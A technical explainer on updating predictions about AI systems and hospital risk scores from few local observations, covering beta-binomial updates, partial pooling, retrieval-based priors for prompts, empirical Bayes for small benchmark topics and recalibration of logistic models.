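# Updating predictions about an AI system for a new user, group or setting from few observations

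## How a few observations change a general prediction

Predictions about an AI system, such as its error rate or the accuracy of its risk estimates, usually come from data on many users or sites. People then apply them to a user or site where they have few observations. Statisticians have developed ways to combine the general figure with those few observations, and the simplest takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a system fails in 5% of tasks on average across its customers, but has failed in 3 of the first 20 tasks for a new customer. What failure rate should the new customer expect?

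Predicting 5% would ignore the three failures, while predicting 15% would rely only on them, and 20 tasks are weak evidence. Taken alone, they give a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. A figure between 5% and 15% seems reasonable, and the hard part is deciding where in that range it should fall.

A context is the user, group, site, task or period for which people want a prediction about the system, in this case the new customer. The 5% is a population prediction, an estimate over many contexts that is available before anyone observes the new one. The prior is the probability distribution for the unknown local rate before the new observations, and the posterior is that distribution updated with those observations. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so a forecast of 5% is calibrated for this customer if about 5 of every 100 of the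 customer's tasks fail.

A prediction that is accurate on average across a population can still be far off for particular groups. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a model of hospital deaths from COVID-19 that researchers checked in 24 patient cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.65. For a new cohort, the 95% prediction interval for that ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model could severely overestimate or severely underestimate deaths there.

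### The update

Let θ be the unknown failure rate at the new customer. The prior has to describe both the average true rate across customers and how the rates vary. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α+β). For example, Beta(2, 38) has a mean of 2/40, or 5%, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.6% and 13.5%.

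If the tasks are independent given θ, the probability of y failures in n tasks is proportional to θ^y × (1−θ)^(n−y). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior. The exponents add, and the product is another beta distribution:

prior Beta(α, β) → posterior Beta(α + y, β + n − y)

Three failures and 17 successes turn Beta(2, 38) into Beta(5, 55), whose mean is (2+3)/(40+20) = 8.3%. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, run this beta-binomial update one output at a time, adding 1 to one of the two parameters after each result. In this example, a failure on the first task would have raised the estimate from 5% to 3/41, or 7.3%, and a success would have lowered it to 4.9%. Most models with several unknowns have no such formula, but a particle filter can approximate the same multiplication of prior by likelihood using many weighted candidate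 values.

Rearranging the posterior mean shows what the update does. With m for the prior mean and k for α + β,

posterior mean = k/(n+k) × m + n/(n+k) × y/n

The updated prediction is a weighted average of the population prediction and the local rate. The prior strength, k, is the number of local observations that the prior counts for. With k = 40 and n = 20, the local data get a weight of one third, and two thirds of 5% plus one third of 15% is 8.3%. If the customer had run 200 tasks with the same 15% failure rate, the local weight would be 200/240 and the prediction would be 13.3%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, write their beta priors directly in terms of an expected rate, m, and a number of pseudo-observations, k, because these are easier to defend than α and β.

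They also use the posterior to estimate the probability that a run of future tasks has no failures, which matters more to many customers. For the next 20 tasks, using the single failure rate of 8.3% gives 0.917^20, or 17.5%, while averaging over the whole posterior gives 22%. The average is higher because the true failure rate may well be below 8.3%, and low rates contribute disproportionately to the probability of a run without failures.

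### Where the prior strength comes from

The prior strength follows from how much the true rates differ between contexts. A beta distribution has variance v = m(1−m)/(k+1), and solving for k gives

k = m(1−m)/v − 1

The outcome of one task at a randomly chosen customer has a total variance of m(1−m). Differences between customers account for a part v of this, and chance within a customer accounts for the rest. The prior strength k is the part due to chance divided by v. When customers hardly differ, k is large and a few local failures are probably bad luck. The more customers differ, the smaller k is and the more those failures should change the prediction for this customer.

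Beta(2, 38) has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. Doubling the standard deviation while keeping the mean at 5% cuts the prior strength from 40 to about 9 and changes the updated prediction by more than three percentage points.

| Spread of true rates between customers | Prior strength k | Weight on the local 15% | Expected failure rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 points | 40 | 33% | 8.3% | 2.8% to 16.5% |
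| 6.8 points | 9.25 | 68% | 11.8% | 3.0% to 25.5% |

A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Both intervals are wide, and both still include the original 5%. The larger spread barely changes the lower end but raises the upper end by nine percentage points, which matters a lot to a customer who has to plan for bad cases.

Real values of k can be far smaller than either of these. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fits beta distributions to the results of 16 language models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Each problem serves as a context. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for about 74% of the variance in outcomes, which by the formula above gives a prior strength of about a third of one observation. A model nearly always or nearly never solved most of the problems, so a single attempt at a new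 problem is a better guide to later attempts at it than the model's average over all the others.

The variance in the formula is that of the true failure rates, which is easy to confuse with that of the observed rates. Suppose the developer has 20 tasks from each past customer. If the true rates have a spread of 3.4 points, the observed rates would have a spread of about 5.9, because chance adds variation. Using 5.9 in the formula gives a prior strength of 13 instead of 40, and a prediction of 11.1% instead of 8.3%.

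With a beta prior, the updated prediction falls between the general rate and the local rate, but with other priors it may not. Suppose 90% of customers have a failure rate of 2% and 10% have a rate of 32%, perhaps because they use a badly supported feature. The average is again 5%. Three failures in 20 tasks are about eight times as probable in the second group as in the first, so the chance that the new customer belongs to the second group rises from 10% to 48%. The expected failure rate becomes 16.3%, which is higher than the local rate of 15%. A single beta prior with the same mean and variance would give 13.0%. To allow for such populations, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit mixtures of one to four beta distributions and use a statistical criterion to choose the number. In their largest collection, of 3,600 science questions, one component was enough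 in every fit made from five trials per question.

### Partial pooling and hierarchical models

So far we have treated the population mean and spread as known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them from other contexts. Two crude methods are complete pooling, which assumes that all contexts share one rate, and no pooling, which estimates each context's rate from its own data alone. Partial pooling uses both a context's own data and data from the other contexts, with weights that depend on how much the contexts differ. Analysts usually do this with a hierarchical model, in which each context has its own parameters, drawn from a population distribution, and the parameters and distribution are estimated together. Complete pooling is the limiting case of zero variance between contexts, and no pooling is the case of infinite variance.

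In a classic demonstration, Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the batting averages of 18 baseball players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. They moved each player's average most of the way toward the group average, giving the player's own record a weight of 0.21, which is equivalent to a prior strength of roughly 170 at-bats. The pooled estimates were closer than the players' early averages to the later results for 15 of the 18 players, and their total squared error was 3.5 times smaller.

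Pooling reduces the total error, but it can make the prediction for an individual worse. Roberto Clemente started the season batting .400, and pooling lowered his predicted average to .290, but he batted .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him because everybody already knew from earlier seasons that he was exceptional. They also tried a version that limits how far pooling can move a player's estimate from his own record. It predicted .351 for Clemente and still cut the total error to a third. The same caution applies to a new customer whose use of the system is obviously unusual, because we know in advance that this customer is not typical of the population.

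Estimating the spread requires data from many contexts. A case study by the developers of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, fits a hierarchical beta model to the same 18 players and finds that the prior strength remains very uncertain, with an 80% interval from about 25 to 225. In the failure example, prior strengths in that range would give expected failure rates from 9.4% down to 5.8%. A full hierarchical analysis averages over the possible values of k, so the final interval includes this uncertainty. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues go further and let the prior's parameters range over intervals, then report the resulting lower and upper bounds. An assessor who could justify only that the prior strength lies between 9 and 40 would report an expected failure rate between 8.3% and 11.8%.

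With language models, pooling improves on simple counting when local data are limited. Tironi and colleagues tested their population model on 104 combinations of language model and benchmark, using a reference of 80 trials per task. They estimated the probability that a system succeeds in all of its next 60 attempts at a task. They also estimated its chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts up to 60. With five trials per task on the science questions, estimates from raw success rates were off by an average of 13.7 percentage points on these two measures, compared with 1.4 for the fitted population model. But when there were at least as many observed trials as attempts being predicted, direct counting was more accurate on both mathematics collections, and Tironi and colleagues recommend an unbiased direct estimator in that case.

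### What can differ in a new context

An overall failure rate depends on several things, and a new customer may differ from the population in any of them. One is the usage mix, or how often different kinds of input occur in a context, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compute overall reliability by multiplying the success rate for each kind of task by that kind's share of use, then adding the results. The same method works for failures. If a system fails in 2% of routine tasks and 17% of difficult ones, and 20% of the population's tasks are difficult, the overall failure rate is 5%. For a customer with 40% difficult tasks it is 8%, even though the failure rate for each kind of task is unchanged.

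The system's behaviour on a given kind of input can also change. The same type of request may fail more often at one site because of local vocabulary, different connected software, or some feature of the users that the categories do not capture. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* makes the same distinction for clinical models, separating variation in case mix from model parameters that no longer hold in the new setting. Differences in how sites record inputs are another cause. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* finds that a model developed on precise measurements gives probabilities that are too extreme when a new site measures less precisely.

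Observed failure rates also depend on how people measure outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues describe a review of 27 studies of models that predict delirium, in which the reported incidence varied widely because the studies diagnosed delirium by different methods and checked for it at different frequencies. The problem is worse for language models, which rarely come with a specification that defines a failure. Kher and colleagues point out that when the grader is itself random, the estimated rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline and not the system alone. A reviewer at the new customer who catches every real failure but also rejects 10% of sound outputs would record a true failure rate of 5% as 14.5%, or about 3 tasks in 20.

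The simple update does not separate differences in usage mix, behaviour and measurement. That may be acceptable if the only goal is to forecast the next recorded failure, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to do. The usage mix can be counted from the inputs before anyone grades an output, and correcting the population prediction for it gives a better prior. That prior may also be stronger, because the usage mix explains part of the variation between customers and so reduces the remaining variance. A change in behaviour shows up only in graded outcomes within each kind of input, so detecting it takes more data. Regrading a sample of outputs by the common standard can check for a suspected difference in measurement.

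### What the simple update assumes

The beta-binomial update treats the 20 tasks as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and that no task was more likely to be recorded because of its outcome. User feedback often breaks this condition. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) models such feedback with separate response rates for good and bad answers. If users report failures four times as often as successes, a customer with a true failure rate of 5% will show failures in about 17% of its feedback, and the update will mistake an ordinary customer for one with a high failure rate. Deliberate selection need not bias the update. Kher and colleagues choose each prompt based on earlier results, and the update stays valid because they keep a separate posterior for every prompt.

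The tasks must also be independent given the local rate. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts with similar meaning into clusters that share one success probability, on the view that near-duplicates are not separate evidence. If the 20 tasks were four batches of five similar ones, with a correlation of 0.5 within a batch, a standard correction would count them as fewer than seven independent tasks, and the estimate would fall back from 8.3% to about 6.4%. Memory carried over between tasks has a similar effect, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session. Ignoring dependence can lead to severe errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined repeated judgments by language-model graders, which tend to repeat their own mistakes. In all 42 settings,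 intervals that treated the judgments as independent did not contain the rate of wrongly accepted answers computed from human labels. A model that allowed for the correlation did much better, though on the harder of two benchmarks its intervals contained that rate in only 57% of settings.

The update also assumes that the new context resembles those behind the prior. The data offer a partial check. Under Beta(2, 38), about 11% of new customers would have three or more failures in their first 20 tasks, so this customer's three failures are mildly unusual and give little reason to think that the customer is of a different kind. The prior gives eight or more failures a chance of about 1 in 2,500, so if there were eight, it would make more sense to question the prior than to average with it. The check is unlikely to detect a customer who differs in some way that doesn't affect the first 20 tasks.

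Finally, the update assumes that the failure rate stays the same from the observations through the forecast period. This stable-parameter assumption often fails when developers retrain the system or users change their habits. Even without retraining, the failure rate on a new customer's first 20 tasks may differ from the later rate if staff spend the first week trying unusual requests and then settle into routine work.

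## Predicting a language model's accuracy on a new task or topic

Developers usually try a new prompt on a handful of examples before they rely on it. Suppose a prompt passes all three of its tests. The beta-binomial update can turn those passes into an expected success rate, but it needs a prior, and a new prompt for a new task has no past customers from whom to estimate one. The prior has to come from other data, such as the results of other prompts, the same model's accuracy on other topics, or the record of earlier models.

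### Why three passed tests nearly certify code but not a prompt

*Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of program. A symbolic program is ordinary code, such as a Python function or a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). A prompt program is a written instruction that a language model carries out anew for each input. For example, a developer could check whether a string is a valid phone number by writing a regular expression or by asking a language model. Python code written by a language model still counts as symbolic, because the distinction depends on what runs after deployment. A prompt program includes the model and its settings, so the same wording on a different model is a different program.

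Zheng and colleagues took 70 tasks from four collections: 20 that require a regular expression, 10 Python exercises, 20 abstract grid puzzles and 20 that require finding the rule that transforms a list. For each task, language models produced ten symbolic programs and ten prompts, making 700 of each. The team then ran every program on about 100 instances of its task and treated the share of correct outputs as the program's true success rate.

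Most of the symbolic programs were either right every time or wrong every time. The prompts' accuracies were spread over the whole range, and many prompts were right almost every time.

Three passes give the same evidence about code as about a prompt, because either one, with success rate θ, passes three independent tests with probability θ³. The conclusions differ because the priors differ. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all symbolic programs are always right, 45% are always wrong, and the other 5% have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Three passes rule out the programs that are always wrong and leave a 98% chance that the tested program is always right. Its expected success rate is 99.5%.

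Now suppose that prompts have success rates of 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, each equally common. Three passes raise a prompt's expected success rate from 61% to 86%, but there is still a 43% chance that its true rate is 80% or lower. A prompt with an 80% success rate passes all three tests about half the time, and one with a 95% rate does so 86% of the time, so three passes do little to tell them apart. If the developer instead starts from a uniform prior over all success rates, a prompt would have to pass 44 tests in a row before the developer could be 90% sure that its rate is above 95%.

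Even for code, three passes can't rule out rare faults. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing all 100 instances, so some of the apparently perfect programs must have such faults. The instances for each task also came from one source, so a user with unusual inputs might find those faults quickly.

The difference between prompts and code also depends on which language model runs the prompts. Zheng and colleagues compared two OpenAI models and found that the prompts' success rates looked more like those of code with GPT-5-mini, the stronger model, than with GPT-4o-mini. Stronger models may narrow the gap further on simple tasks, so a prior estimated with an old model can be too pessimistic and too diffuse for a new one.

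### Building a prior from similar tasks and prompts

The distribution for all prompts is too broad to help much with a particular one. Zheng and colleagues narrow it with a five-step method called Retrieved Approximate Prior (RAP), which needs a few graded examples from the new domain and a corpus of other tasks and prompts. In this part of their work, each prompt has to handle a whole domain, such as law questions or errands in a simulated household.

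1. Retrieve similar tasks. An embedding model converts the text of each task into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each local example, RAP takes the 100 closest tasks in the corpus and merges the resulting sets.
2. Retrieve prompts that behave alike. RAP runs the new prompt on the retrieved tasks. For every prompt in the corpus, it counts the tasks on which that prompt and the new one are both right or both wrong, and it keeps the five prompts with the highest counts.
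3. Form the prior. A retrieved prompt with 80 successes and 20 failures on the retrieved tasks contributes the distribution Beta(81, 21). The prior is a mixture of five such components, each with a weight of 1/5.
4. Adjust the strength. RAP compares each component with the distribution that the local results alone would give under a uniform prior. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. RAP multiplies both parameters of the component by one minus this distance. If they still add up to more than 40, it scales them down until they total 40.
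5. Update. RAP adds the local passes and failures to the two parameters of every component. The mean of the new mixture is the predicted success rate.

In this example, the cap reduces Beta(81, 21) to about Beta(31.8, 8.2). Five passes and five failures on the local tests would then lower that component's mean from 79% to 74%.

Zheng and colleagues tested RAP on 60 prompt programs that covered six academic subjects, Python programming and two kinds of household errand. They used the success rate on 200 held-out tasks as the true rate. They treated one domain at a time as new, with a corpus that contained either other tasks from that domain or none.

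The first baseline used no corpus and started from a uniform prior. The second built its prior from the results of every corpus prompt on every corpus task. RAP predicted the true rates best whether or not the corpus covered the new domain. Tasks from the same domain improved its predictions, especially when there were few local examples, and so did a larger corpus. The paper plots these comparisons without giving numbers for the size of the gain, but it reports that the gain over the uniform prior was smaller with GPT-5-mini than with GPT-4o-mini.

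The comparison with the uniform prior also favours RAP because RAP runs the new prompt on at least 100 retrieved tasks in addition to the local examples, and the baseline doesn't have those results. A stronger baseline would start from the new prompt's own success rate on the retrieved tasks, without using results from other prompts. If that baseline did equally well, the second step would be unnecessary.

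### Checking RAP's update

The fifth step leaves out part of Bayes' rule. When a prior is a mixture, the local results should also change the weights of the components, as they did for the two groups of customers with failure rates of 2% and 32%. The new weight of component i is proportional to

old weight × B(α_i + a, β_i + b) / B(α_i, β_i)

where a and b are the local passes and failures and B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. The ratio is the probability that the component gave to the observed sequence of results. RAP's published formula keeps every weight at 1/K, where K is the number of retrieved prompts.

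A prior might have just two equally weighted components, Beta(18, 2) and Beta(10, 10), with means of 90% and 50%. The probability of three passes in a row is 0.74 under the first and 0.14 under the second. After three passes, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the first from 50% to 84%, and the expected success rate becomes 86%. It would be 74% if each component were updated but the weights stayed equal.

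| Local results | RAP's equal weights | Reweighted by Bayes' rule | New weight of Beta(18, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 passes | 74% | 86% | 84% |
| 2 passes, 1 failure | 70% | 66% | 38% |
| 1 pass, 2 failures | 65% | 51% | 9% |
| 3 failures | 61% | 44% | 2% |

With fixed weights, the prediction changes too little in response to test results. A prompt that fails all three tests still gets a predicted success rate of 61%, because half of the forecast comes from a component that these failures have nearly ruled out. The error is smaller when the components are similar, as they often will be if RAP has found five prompts that behave alike. With Beta(36, 4) and Beta(28, 12), the predicted success rate after three passes is 81% with equal weights and 85% with the correct ones.

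The same omission probably hurts the whole-corpus baseline more. That baseline has no cap on prior strength, and most domains supply 400 tasks to the corpus, so each of its components can count for more than 2,000 observations. Ten local results then move a component's mean by less than half a percentage point. Since the weights are also fixed, the local tests barely change the baseline's predictions. If the experiments followed the published formula, RAP's advantage over this baseline is weak evidence that retrieval is needed, because a whole-corpus prior with correctly updated weights could shift quickly toward the prompts whose success rates match the local results.

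The strength adjustment uses the local results twice, first to set each component's strength and then to update the component, although Bayes' rule allows each observation to count only once. The resulting posterior is therefore not a proper measure of uncertainty. In practice the adjustment will seldom have any effect, because the cap of 40 usually overrides it. With 100 retrieved tasks, a component starts with a strength of 102, so the multiplier has to fall below 0.39 to bring the strength under the cap. That requires an extreme disagreement, such as a new prompt that fails all three local tests when the retrieved prompt succeeded on 95% of the retrieved tasks.

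So RAP in effect treats each component as worth 40 local tests. By the variance formula for the beta distribution, a strength of 40 at 80% accuracy means that the local rate typically differs from the rate on the retrieved tasks by about 6 percentage points. If the typical difference is 12 points, the strength should be about 10. A developer could estimate this difference by taking prompts with known results in several domains from the corpus, treating one domain as new, and comparing the rate on the retrieved tasks with the true rate in that domain.

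Predictions for a new topic may be far off in some cases. Zheng and colleagues found that chemistry and engineering questions are closely similar as text, but prompts' success rates are distributed quite differently in the two subjects.

### Estimating accuracy on small topics

Often the new context is one topic in a benchmark, and the same model has already answered many questions on the other topics. A law firm, for example, might have ten graded questions on maritime contracts and thousands on other subjects. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) uses empirical Bayes for such cases, which estimates the prior from the data on all the topics and then treats it as known.

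Their estimator averages two figures. The first is the model's accuracy on the topic's own questions, which is unbiased but noisy for a small topic. The second comes from a regression that predicts accuracy from the topic's text, the model's confidence and the identity of the model. It is less noisy but may be wrong for this particular topic. The combined estimate is

A/(A + s²) × local accuracy + s²/(A + s²) × regression prediction

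Here s² is the variance in the local accuracy due to chance, and A is the regression's average squared error minus the part due to chance. In the failure example, the variance between customers plays the role of A.

Suppose the model answers 7 of the 10 maritime questions correctly and the regression predicts 50%. If the regression is typically off by 10 points, A is 0.01. The variance s² is 0.7 × 0.3/10, or 0.021, so the local result gets a weight of 32% and the estimate is 56%. With 70 correct answers out of 100, the weight would be 83% and the estimate 67%.

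Fogliato and colleagues tested this method on a dozen multiple-choice datasets with four small language models. They repeatedly drew samples in which some topics had as few as ten questions, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full data. The estimates' mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the local accuracies and 20% lower than that of the regression. The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than those based on local data alone, but they were somewhat too narrow, since the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time, though in most cases at least 90%.

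On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, the local accuracies alone had a lower mean squared error (0.0010) than the empirical Bayes combination (0.0016). The regression alone had an error of 0.0195. The topics in that collection are mostly large, so the local accuracies had little noise to remove, and combining them with the poor regression made the estimates slightly worse.

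The usual variance formula can also mislead when the sample is small. If all ten answers are correct, it gives s² = 0, so the estimator puts all its weight on the local result and the estimated accuracy is 100%, even though ten answers leave considerable uncertainty. An analyst can avoid this by using a beta prior or by computing s² from the regression's prediction instead of the local rate.

Fogliato and colleagues also removed groups of predictors from the regression to see which mattered. The model's identity and its confidence scores were the most useful, and the text embeddings of the topics added little. The best guide to a model's accuracy on an obscure topic was therefore its overall performance. Together with the chemistry and engineering example, this suggests that the text similarity in RAP's first step may contribute less than the behavioural similarity in its second.

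Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues pool results across the subdomains within a domain but treat whole domains, such as coding and law, as independent, reasoning that they require different competencies. Under that assumption, a thousand coding results leave the prediction for law unchanged. This is a cautious choice for an assessor who must defend every step, but it discards information if models that do well in one domain tend to do well in the other.

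*HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can pool results at several levels at once. It fits hierarchical regression models in which a language model's success rate depends on an overall level plus effects for the domain, subdomain and question. These regressions usually work with the log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)), so that effects can be added without producing a rate below 0 or above 1. The prediction for a subdomain with no results comes from the population distribution of subdomain effects. If a model's typical accuracy is 80% and the subdomain effects have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log-odds scale, then 95% of new subdomains will have an accuracy between 45% and 95%. Only results from the new subdomain, or knowledge of what makes a subdomain hard, can narrow that range.

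UK AISI tried HiBayES on three evaluations. The first tested one model on several benchmarks of different sizes, and HiBayES estimated its performance in each domain and overall without the padding or discarding of data that a conventional test may require. The second compared two models across subdomains. HiBayES found differences similar to those from conventional tests but described their uncertainty more fully. The third used GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, on which models solved many tasks either always or never. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary between tasks, fitted those results better than a binomial model.

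These trials concern existing results, and UK AISI lists better prediction across related tasks and domains as future work. In related work, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical models to check whether ending an evaluation early would change its conclusions. It compares full runs of 2,000 trials with the part of each run before the stopping point.

### Predicting individual answers from 100 reference questions

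A user may want to know which answers are likely to be right, not only how many. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) predicted whether a new model would answer individual questions correctly. They trained a classifier on the results of earlier models, using as inputs the text features of each question and each model's record of successes and failures on a fixed reference set. They then ran the new model on the reference set and gave the classifier its record. The method doesn't require correct answers to the questions whose outcomes it predicts.

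They tested it on two collections, one with 4,285 questions and 30 models from various companies, the other with 37,529 questions and 14 OpenAI models. The new models differed substantially from those in the training data. In the OpenAI collection, for example, the classifier learned from models up to GPT-3.5 and then had to predict GPT-4's successes.

The predictions stopped improving at about 100 reference questions, and questions picked at random did as well as those picked by more elaborate methods. When the new questions were of the same kind as the training questions, the classifier predicted nearly as well as one trained on the new model's own answers to thousands of questions. It also nearly always matched or beat predictions that used only the earlier models or only the new model's 100 results, as one would expect from partial pooling.

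The predictions were much worse on kinds of question that were missing from the training data, such as arithmetic. In some of those tests, even the classifier trained on the new model's own answers did poorly. The 100 results describe the new model, so they can't make up for a lack of evidence about the new kind of question.

Pacchiardi and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks successes above failures, not whether its probabilities match the actual success rate. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a classifier that assigns 51% to every success and 49% to every failure has a perfect AUC of 1, but its average prediction is close to 50%. A user could forecast accuracy in a new context by averaging the predicted probabilities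 over a sample of inputs from that context, which would account for its mix of uses, but the probabilities would need to be recalibrated first.

To estimate an overall success rate on one task, it may be enough to grade a sample of local tests and use the observed rate. With 100 tests and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of that rate is 4 percentage points. The reference set is more useful when there are many local inputs but few have known correct answers.

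### Asking a language model for the prior

Some researchers ask a language model for a prior instead of using a corpus. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, audited this practice on small regression problems, where the unknown quantities are coefficients, such as the effect of floor area on the price of a house. The audit did not ask for priors on an AI system's accuracy, so its results apply here only as a warning about how good such guesses tend to be.

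The clearest benefit came on 1,434 house sales in New York City from May and June 2026, which the language model could not have seen in training. With 20 sales to learn from, a prior centred on the model's guesses reduced the typical prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. The gain was 2.2% with 50 sales, and there was no gain with 100. Across 18 further problems, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, the guesses clearly improved predictions on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%, made them worse on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight.

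The model's stated uncertainty was a poor guide to which case applied. Its 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu therefore looked for ways to use the data to decide how far to trust the guess. One was an all-or-nothing rule that accepts the guess if it is close enough to a first estimate from the data. This rule accepted some harmful guesses, and its error was up to 13.9% above that of the best option. Another was a mixture of the guess and a vague prior, weighted by how well each predicted the data. Its error was no more than 7.5% above that of the best option.

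The mixture applies the reweighting that is missing from RAP, and it works equally well for accuracy rates. Suppose a language model estimates that a new prompt will succeed 90% of the time, and the developer encodes this as Beta(18, 2). After two passes and three failures, that prior alone would still predict an 80% success rate. If the developer instead mixes it half and half with a uniform prior, the same five results cut the estimate's weight from 50% to 9%, and the prediction falls to 46%. If the prompt passes all five tests, the mixture predicts 91%, compared with 92% from the estimate alone, so the developer gets much better protection against a bad estimate with very little loss when the estimate is good.

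An average of 20 guesses was no more accurate than a single guess. The errors of different guesses had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, whether the guesses came from the same model, from reworded questions or from models by two different companies. Most of these tests used one small model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the correlation between the strongest models is less certain.

### Why related prompts count for less than their number

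A standard formula shows how little such repetition adds. If n estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of all n is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 20 guesses and a correlation of 0.95, that is 1.05. An analyst who treated the 20 guesses as independent would make the prior about 19 times too strong.

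Test prompts have the same problem in a milder form, so *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives prompts with similar meaning a shared success rate. Its statistical model also estimates how many independent groups a set of prompts contains, starting with a broad prior centred on about half the number of prompts. For each candidate number of groups, the model groups the prompts by the similarity of their embeddings. It then weights that number by how well the grouping accounts for the observed successes and failures.

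The experiments covered two language models with 2.8 billion parameters each, very small by current standards, and four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses. Each model answered every prompt 25 times. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent observations by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping the prompts reduced the mean absolute error of predictions for held-out prompts by 4% to 73%.

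The researchers divided the data so that every part had a similar share of each group, so the held-out prompts came from the same groups as the others. The reductions therefore measure how well the model predicts another variation on a known idea. A prompt built on a new idea is harder to predict, and the number of groups matters more for predicting it than the number of prompts.

Grouping can also change what an analyst is estimating. The statistical model gives every group equal weight, however many prompts it contains. For one of the language models, this lowered the estimated success rate on a set of attacks from 31% to 26%. Neither figure suits a user whose inputs are spread differently over the groups, who needs an average weighted by their own mix of inputs.

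The intervals from this model can still be too narrow. On a set of attacks that make a language model repeat itself, one way of computing the embeddings gave an interval of 64% to 69% and another gave 70% to 76%. These intervals don't overlap, so neither can have included the uncertainty about how to group the prompts.

RAP's retrieved tasks are especially likely to be related because RAP chooses them for their similarity to the same few examples. If the factors from the attack prompts applied to them, 100 retrieved tasks would be worth between 18 and 77 independent ones. The cap of 40 falls within that range and so offsets some of the overcounting, although Zheng and colleagues chose it because moderate values predicted well. The local tests can be overcounted too. Three passes on near-copies of one question may be worth little more than one pass, which would lower the expected success rate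 under the uniform prior from 80% to about 67%.

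## Moving a hospital risk score to a new hospital or a later year

A hospital that adopts a published risk score starts with more information than a developer who has just written a prompt. Researchers have already estimated, often from thousands of patients, how age, lung function and other measurements relate to the outcome. The hospital then collects a few dozen or a few hundred outcomes of its own, and its statisticians have to decide how much of the published model to change in response.

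### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Northwell Health, a group of hospitals in the New York area, developed a survival score for COVID-19 patients in the spring of 2020. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, tracked its accuracy over the next two years. At a hospital excluded from the development data, the score had an AUC of 0.772. Among the 25,677 patients admitted later, the AUC was 0.758, so the score ranked patients almost as well as before. But the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities grew from about 5 percentage points to 12, because the share of patients who died within 28 days had fallen from 23% to 11%.

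AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If better treatment halves every patient's odds of dying, one patient's risk might fall from 40% to 25% and another's from 10% to about 5%. Their order is the same, but the old score is now too high for both. Errors of this size affect decisions. Levy and colleagues weighed the benefit of correctly identifying high-risk patients against the harm of false alarms, and found that over a wide range of relative weights, using the outdated score would have led to worse decisions than using no score.

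Many risk scores are logistic models, which add up the predictors on the log-odds scale:

L = log(p/(1−p)) = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ

The coefficients β describe how risk differs between patients. The intercept α reflects factors that raise or lower every patient's risk, such as the standard of care or how carefully staff look for complications. A new hospital can easily differ in these respects even if age and lung function have the same effects there. In that case, only the intercept is wrong.

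### Four sizes of update

The table lists four ways to correct a logistic model, from the smallest change to the largest. L is the log-odds from the original model, and the last column gives the number of patients with the rarer outcome, usually deaths or complications.

| Update | New log-odds | Assumption | Outcomes needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | a + L | Every patient's odds are wrong by the same factor | 50 |
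| Rescale with intercept and slope | a + b × L | The predictors keep their relative importance | 100 to 200 |
| Re-estimate the coefficients | a + c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ | The same predictors matter, in the same form | At least 20 per coefficient |
| Refit from scratch | Any new formula | The local data suffice on their own | Several hundred to thousands |

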